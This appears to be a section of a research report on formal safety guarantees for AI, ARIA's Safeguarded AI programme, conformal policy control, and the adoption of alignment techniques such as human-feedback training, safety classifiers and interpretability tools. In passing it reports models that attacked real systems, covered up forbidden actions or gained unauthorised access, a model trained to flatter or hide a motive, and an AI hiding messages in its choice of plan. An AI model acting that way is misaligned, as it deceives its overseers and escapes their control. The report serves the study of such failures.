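If the probability of failure is one in 10,000 per hour, the probability of avoiding failure is 99.8% over a day but 42% over a year. Approving plans one hour at a time does not stop the risk from adding up, but it lets the operator correct the model as new data arrive.

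Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares the model with actual conditions. If a heatwave pushed demand to 170 MW, the lines would have to carry 110 MW, and the proof would no longer cover the failure of a line. The monitor should detect when demand passes 150 MW and hand control to a simple, trusted backup system. Switching the AI off without a backup could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

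Where a full proof is impossible, the verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some estimates that would become correct with unlimited computation. These estimates give a much weaker guarantee than such a limit, because an operator who stops the calculation after a day may not know how far off the estimate is.

### Checking the plan instead of the network

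Neural-network verifiers try to prove something about the network itself, which works only for networks far smaller than a modern language model. In the grid example, the verifier checks the AI's plan instead of the AI. It would reject any plan that it could not prove safe in the model of the grid, even if the AI had a trillion parameters or was trying to cause a blackout.

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the advantage with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. A model of a power grid may likewise be simpler than a network that runs the grid well. However, the operator has to check every plan and needs a sound model of everything relevant that the plan could affect. A proof that an image classifier keeps the same label needs no such model.

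A clever AI might still misuse its freedom to choose between acceptable plans, for example by hiding a message in its choice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests that the verifier could also require a proof that the plan is the only correct answer. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit of information.

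Ammann points to current or near-future uses in aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles, but these are narrow control systems. No developer appears to sell a general-purpose AI whose every action must pass such a verifier. Amazon's service is probably the closest product, but it does not predict the effects of an answer.

### Machines that refuse unproven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building proof checks into hardware. Each program would carry a proof that it meets a specification, and processors would run only programs with valid proofs. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would likewise perform only actions that come with a valid proof. Even a very intelligent AI could not get a false proof past a reliable checker.

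Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs running on this hardware would be ordinary code with proofs, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods and turn them into such code, while people, with AI's help, kept control of the specifications. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those not used in training.

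But addition has a short specification, and programmers already knew how to code it. Nobody knows how to write a good chatbot as ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If that is right, companies that switched to formally verified code would lose customers to those that kept using neural networks.

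The scheme also needs global standards, because a developer could otherwise buy processors that run any program. No chip maker appears to sell an AI processor that requires such proofs.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and will end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other systems act only within proved limits, and to try it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It hoped that success would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

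ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funded 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In April 2025 it announced nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, that would work on safety guarantees for particular sectors (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that would have paid a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the skills the programme needed, so ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

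ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme was meant to show a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service, in case companies decided not to release high-risk models openly. ARIA said the companies' rapid progress had disproved that assumption. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann wrote in her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

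In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA announced £20 million for the new direction. Teams would work in eight-week sprints so that they could adjust their goals as AI improved. By early December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

The results so far are mostly theory, tools and prototypes. One team from the first phase interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now developing products with industrial partners. ARIA reports no system in regular use with the kind of guarantee the programme first promised.

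The move to cybersecurity makes sense because companies already use formally verified software there. But the programme now does much less to test its original claim that a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI safe to use in the physical world.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that existing proofs cover software and not what happens in the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

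He also doubts that researchers can model the threats that matter most. He argues that to predict how a new virus would affect people, they would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data they would need to start such a simulation. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

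Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. In the grid model, the town's demand can take any value between 120 and 150 MW, and the proof covers every value in that range.

For viruses, Ammann would check whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. A DNA synthesis machine could then reject every sequence that might encode such a protein. This test would not require simulating a human body, but it would block some useful gene therapies and miss other dangers, such as a gene that makes bacteria produce a poison.

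Criticizing Tegmark and Omohundro's broad demand for safety, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requirement is much easier to specify, but it gives no protection against new pathogens.

Erring on the safe side can also make a model useless. If the grid model allowed for demand of up to 300 MW, the verifier would reject every plan, because the lines and the gas plant can together supply only 260 MW. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. Every guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor checks whether they still hold, so the same commenter was unfair to argue that a system with a real guarantee would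 need no monitor.

The doubt about over-approximations is harder to dismiss for systems that include people. Another commenter asked how anyone could construct an over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. This is a large concession, since chatbots are among the most widely used AI products.

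Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought its help with building models and writing specifications would come too late. Proofs have since become much easier to produce. Ammann thinks AI assistants will also draft models and find gaps in specifications, with people checking the results. ARIA's recent choices suggest that this is easier for software, whose surroundings people can describe more exactly than a city or a human body.

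### Defining harm and enforcing the proof

Even a perfect model would not specify what the verifier should forbid. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A rule against false images would miss a genuine photograph, which can still mislead people when presented out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes are risky. For example, a chatbot required to minimise complaints might learn to flatter users instead of helping them.

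These proposals avoid defining harm in general. Engineers can often list the states that a particular system must never enter, such as an overloaded power line. Ammann describes an even easier requirement, that the AI keep the system in a state from which a simple backup controller could return it to safety. On a power grid, the AI could try any schedule that left the backup enough time to start a gas plant before a line overheated. This works where engineers know how to recover, but a chatbot cannot take back dangerous advice once someone has acted on it.

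Proponents add that other safety methods also need some account of what people want, and that outsiders can at least criticise a written specification. This is an advantage over a company's private training instructions, although a public specification can still be wrong.

Dickson's last objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesis machine cannot easily check that its circuits match the proof and contain no backdoor. The user of an online chatbot can check even less, because the company could show a proof about one model and run another. Dickson concludes that relying on such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

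Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system and that tamper-resistant hardware can protect the link, but she agrees that people would have to trust the hardware. In her 2026 thesis, she still treats this as an open problem and notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them.

Even with a proof, a company that finds the gatekeeper slow or restrictive can connect the same AI directly to the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them. They expect the cost to fall with use, because developers could check new AI systems against existing specifications. This reuse would help an electricity company that replaces its AI every year, but a hospital would need a different world model.

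### Statistical limits on an agent's errors

A developer who cannot model the world may still be able to limit how often an AI makes a certain kind of mistake. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with methods related to conformal prediction. A policy is the rule by which an AI chooses its actions. The developer starts with an old policy that is known to be safe enough and a new one that should perform better but might be riskier. The method determines how far the AI may move from the old policy towards the new one.

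Suppose a medical chatbot gives cautious answers to 90% of questions and detailed answers to the other 10%. If 1% of the cautious answers and 9% of the detailed ones contain a false claim, its overall error rate is 1.8%. If a new version gives detailed answers half the time, and each kind of answer is as reliable as before, the error rate will be 5%.

The developer can estimate this rate before releasing the new version by reweighting the old records, as in weighted conformal prediction, with each detailed answer counting as five. If the developer accepts errors in 3% of answers, the chatbot can give detailed answers a quarter of the time, or 2.5 times as often as before. The system reaches this mix by generating answers and rejecting some of them, which takes extra computation but no retraining.

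In practice, the developer has only a limited sample of old answers. Trying many settings and choosing the least strict one that looks safe would favour settings whose risk the sample happened to underestimate. The method therefore starts with the safest setting and loosens it while the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within the developer's limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected risk of the resulting policy is no higher than that limit.

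The proof needs several assumptions. The developer must know how likely each policy is to choose each action, and the penalty for a single mistake must have an upper limit. Replacing one old record must not change the chosen setting much. The world must also respond to each action as it did before, and new questions must come from the same source as the old ones. If the new chatbot seems more helpful and people start asking it harder questions, the guarantee no longer applies.

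The researchers tested their methods on three tasks. In medical question answering, the underlying risk-control method limited the share of false claims while keeping more of the true ones than existing methods did. The second task was active learning, in which a program chooses which data to collect and learn from next. Earlier methods' guarantees for this task held only as the amount of data grew without limit, but the new method's guarantees hold for a finite sample. In the third task, a program designed biological molecules, and a moderate risk limit improved the results because the program wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

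Angelopoulos, who co-wrote the guide to conformal prediction discussed earlier, published related guarantees in 2026 for settings that change the loss itself. Prinster and colleagues' method instead changes how the AI acts. There is no sign yet of a developer using either in a product.

Conformal policy control is much easier to apply than a world model, but its guarantee is much weaker. Like conformal coverage, the limit holds only on average, so most of the chatbot's errors could concern the same disease. The method also cannot be used to approve an action that the old policy would never take, because the old records contain no evidence about it. It is therefore better suited to gradual improvements than to an AI with new abilities.

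Very rare disasters also make guarantees difficult, as rare diseases do in medicine. Establishing that a system causes at most one catastrophe per million actions would take about three million past cases without one, and nobody could safely collect such data from a system that might be dangerous.

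## What the record implies for the adoption of alignment techniques

An aligned AI system tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Developers use several techniques to make their models more aligned or to catch failures. None of the three discussed below has a formal guarantee, but adopting one is much like adopting private training or a fairness algorithm, because in each case the developer gives something up now to make a later harm less likely.

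### The alignment tax and three other questions

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra development time, extra computation or loss of capability that can come with aligning a model. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written in the title of a 2017 article, listed in EA Forum's *alignment tax*, that aligning a very general AI "adds significant development time". Christiano spoke of a possible tension between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is competent.

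LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment eliminates all performance, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between. Christiano distinguished between persuading developers to accept the tax and reducing it. Researchers can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those that are already easy to align.

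The history of formal guarantees suggests that removing the alignment tax would not be enough to get alignment techniques adopted, because developers may still have no reason to use them. Split conformal prediction, for example, does not reduce accuracy, yet there is little evidence that companies use it.

It therefore makes sense to ask four questions about any alignment technique. The first is whether it slows or weakens the model, and private training does badly on this unless a company has an enormous amount of data. The second is whether an ordinary team can use it correctly, and fairness toolkits do badly on this. The third is whether its claim matches the harm people fear, where proofs about tiny changes to pixels do badly, and the fourth is who gains from it, where private analysis of chatbot conversations does badly.

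### Training on human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably follow instructions. To improve it, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

Pr[people prefer A to B] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly.

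Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it probably spread because it made products better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, a loss OpenAI called an alignment tax, but the company recovered much of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year, and competitors also adopted it for their chatbots.

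Human-feedback training does well on three of the four questions. It costs little, the companies that build large models have the staff to use it, and both they and their customers notice the benefit immediately. It does worse on the fourth, which is whether the method's claim matches the harm. The method rewards answers that people prefer, but people may prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, or miss a mistake in work they don't understand. Safety researchers worry most about models that are more capable than the people judging them, and human preferences are least informative for those models. A technique can therefore become standard across an industry while leaving much of the original problem unsolved.

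### Safety classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do nothing for a customer who asks harmless questions, so they are a harder test of whether developers will accept an alignment tax. The classifiers screen conversations and block answers that could help someone do serious harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

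Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra computation and refusals limited how far the first system could be deployed.

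Anthropic then changed the design in three steps. It first replaced the separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that reads each answer together with the question, which was more robust but used about 50% more computation. Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and passes only about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation, so Anthropic finally replaced it with a linear probe. The probe takes numbers that the language model has already calculated while writing its answer, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up to estimate how likely the content is to be harmful. This takes almost no extra computation.

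The table shows the four versions. The second and third figures for computation are estimates based on the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues give. The last two columns come from red-teaming, in which Anthropic invited people to try to defeat the system.

| Version | Extra computation | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for question and answer | about 36% | 226,000 | 2 |
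| Small classifier in front | about 7% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe in front | about 1% | 198,000 | 1 |

Wrongful refusals seem to have fallen as well. The first version added about 3,800 refusals per million requests, while the final system flagged 500 per million (0.05% of traffic). The figures are not quite comparable, because the later one comes from a trial in which the classifier ran in the background on real traffic.

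The evidence that the system became cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it became more robust. If the final version had been no more robust than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also tested the versions on different language models and changed the test questions along the way. Unlike a proof, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming cannot rule out attacks that nobody tried.

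The computation required clearly mattered, since Anthropic cut the extra amount its classifiers need to about a twentieth and now describes the system as ready for production. But the company kept working on the classifiers when they still needed far more computation, probably because it feared a specific disaster that it could describe in a few pages of rules. Microsoft likewise accepted the effort of producing thousands of lines of specification to protect its cloud's networks. The classifiers, though, address only people who misuse a model in a few dangerous fields, not a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

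### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to explain its behaviour. Anthropic's team long aimed for a complete explanation, which might have let developers predict what a model would do in untested situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to explain a model completely, but is making progress on translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

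Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. In several incidents, models had attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one tool of this kind. One copy of a language model turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model, into a short text. A second copy estimates the numbers from that text alone. Anthropic trains both copies to make this estimate as accurate as possible, on the theory that a text that allows a good estimate must contain much of the information in the original numbers.

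To test the tool, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and set an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The texts can contain invented details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

In May 2026, the tool required too much computation for large-scale monitoring because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, reading one activation for each token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating three million tokens. This matters much less in an audit before release, where researchers can choose a few revealing moments. Anthropic used the tool this way on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Production monitors presumably use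 versions that need less computation or read only selected activity.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with measurable results, as its members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, understanding each neuron would not by itself prove anything about the behaviour of the whole model, just as engineers can read every line of an ordinary program and still miss a bug.

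Developers adopted the parts of interpretability that answered an urgent question or saved money, such as the probe that made the safety classifiers cheap, without waiting for a complete theory. Researchers who work only towards complete guarantees may therefore miss chances to have a partial result used. The opposite risk is that a company treats a partial tool as complete, as some users of fairness toolkits did when a few numbers looked good enough.

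### How far the comparison holds

Some companies in this record also build the AI models that alignment techniques are meant for. Google, for example, trains its keyboard models with differential privacy and builds some of the most capable AI models. Its managers will probably weigh the costs of alignment techniques in similar ways. Deadlines are a problem in both fields. The testers at the South American software firm blamed them for gaps in fairness testing, and a laboratory racing to release a model has even less time.

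Competition may be the strongest similarity. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, so he had a professional interest in outside scrutiny. But he had also seen the pressure from inside Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful.

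However, an AI developer bears more of the loss from a misaligned model than a data company bears from a privacy leak. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and may cancel the contract, whereas a user whose data leak from a trained model may never find out. Anthropic had a similar incentive to act after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, lists changes the company had made within a month and describes a planned independent review by METR.

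This argument is weaker for the worst harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $1 trillion causes an accident that costs the world $20 trillion. Even if the accident destroys the company, its owners lose only 5% of that amount. In the adoption calculation for formal guarantees, L includes nearly all the damage from a bad coding agent but only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Companies are therefore likely to fix everyday misalignment without much outside pressure, but to spend too little on preventing rare disasters. Anthropic also made its changes after the incidents, and a catastrophe might leave no opportunity to learn from it.

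A second difference is that a few laboratories decide for most of the market. The Privacy Sandbox needed thousands of advertisers and websites to change their systems, whereas Anthropic can put a classifier in front of its own models and protect every conversation on its service at once. As with Amazon's policy checker, customers don't have to understand the method. It is easier for a few laboratories to agree, but they still compete with one another.

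Governments have also begun to ask for outside checks. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

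These commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. New York's law on hiring tools is a warning, because it required audits without setting a minimum result, and the city enforced it weakly. The new accord is more specific about who must act, but a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

Government reviewers may not be independent either. Staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, part of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Commerce Department also banned noise in official statistics with immediate effect, and a safety standard that depends on the department could disappear as quickly.

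The comparison helps predict how laboratories will treat safety work that costs them money and mainly protects outsiders. It is a poor guide to how they will treat work that also improves the product, and it offers little evidence of how companies would behave if governments required outside checks.

### What researchers can do

The best-supported advice is to keep a technique's overhead low and build it into something developers already use. Verified cryptography reached millions of people through Firefox, Rust's memory checks come with the compiler, and Anthropic's classifiers became practical when their compute overhead fell to about 1%. Turning a technique on by default also protects customers who lack the skill to set it up. Low overhead is not enough, so researchers also need to show that the technique prevents a failure the developer already fears.

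Researchers should also state each claim with its assumptions. For a classifier, they should name the kinds of harm it covers, the model it guards, the share of harmless traffic it flags, and who tested it and for how long. The claim "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" is true of one set of automated tests, but readers could easily take it as a promise about all attacks. Leaving out details can also easily mislead people, as with Google's data on people's movements, where the unit of privacy is unclear. But there is hardly any evidence that clearer claims lead more companies to adopt a method.

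Another useful step would be to interview teams that considered an alignment technique and rejected it. Laboratories publish their successes, so the histories of human feedback, classifiers and interpretability come mostly from people who made the techniques work. In interviews at companies that don't use differential privacy, most people were simply unfamiliar with the method. The reasons for rejecting alignment techniques are probably different, since large laboratories employ specialists, but they are hard to predict.

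The record gives less support to waiting for full proofs, since guaranteed safe AI has not yet led to a general-purpose product. That is a reason to develop partial methods alongside the proofs, which are still worth pursuing because testing cannot rule out very rare catastrophes.

### What policymakers can do

Regulators can reward stronger evidence, though US health privacy rules do not. An AI rule could, for example, require less frequent inspections of developers whose safety claims rest on better evidence. The record clearly supports the diagnosis but only moderately supports the remedy, because no case described so far shows adoption rising because a regulator gave such credit.

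Regular inspection has better support, because it was the main reason US lenders maintained fair-lending teams. New York's audit law achieved much less. The White House deadlines would be more likely to matter if they came with dates for completing audits and stated consequences for failing them. These cases concern discrimination, though, where inspectors have had decades to work out what to measure.

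Auditors also need the right to choose new tests after a company has finalised its model, so that the company cannot train the model to pass them. The mathematical support for this applies most directly to questions with correct answers, and an auditor looking for deception in a capable agent has no simple error rate to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a form of access that could help. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Since Anthropic would be inviting its own examiners, a government could make the arrangement more credible by setting the terms.

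Lawmakers could also make developers pay for more of the harm they cause to outsiders, which would justify more spending on safety under the adoption calculation. The threat of fines did motivate at least one Canadian company, but that is weak evidence for a rule about catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it has, so liability works best for harms that a developer could survive paying for. Rules that apply before release have to deal with larger harms.
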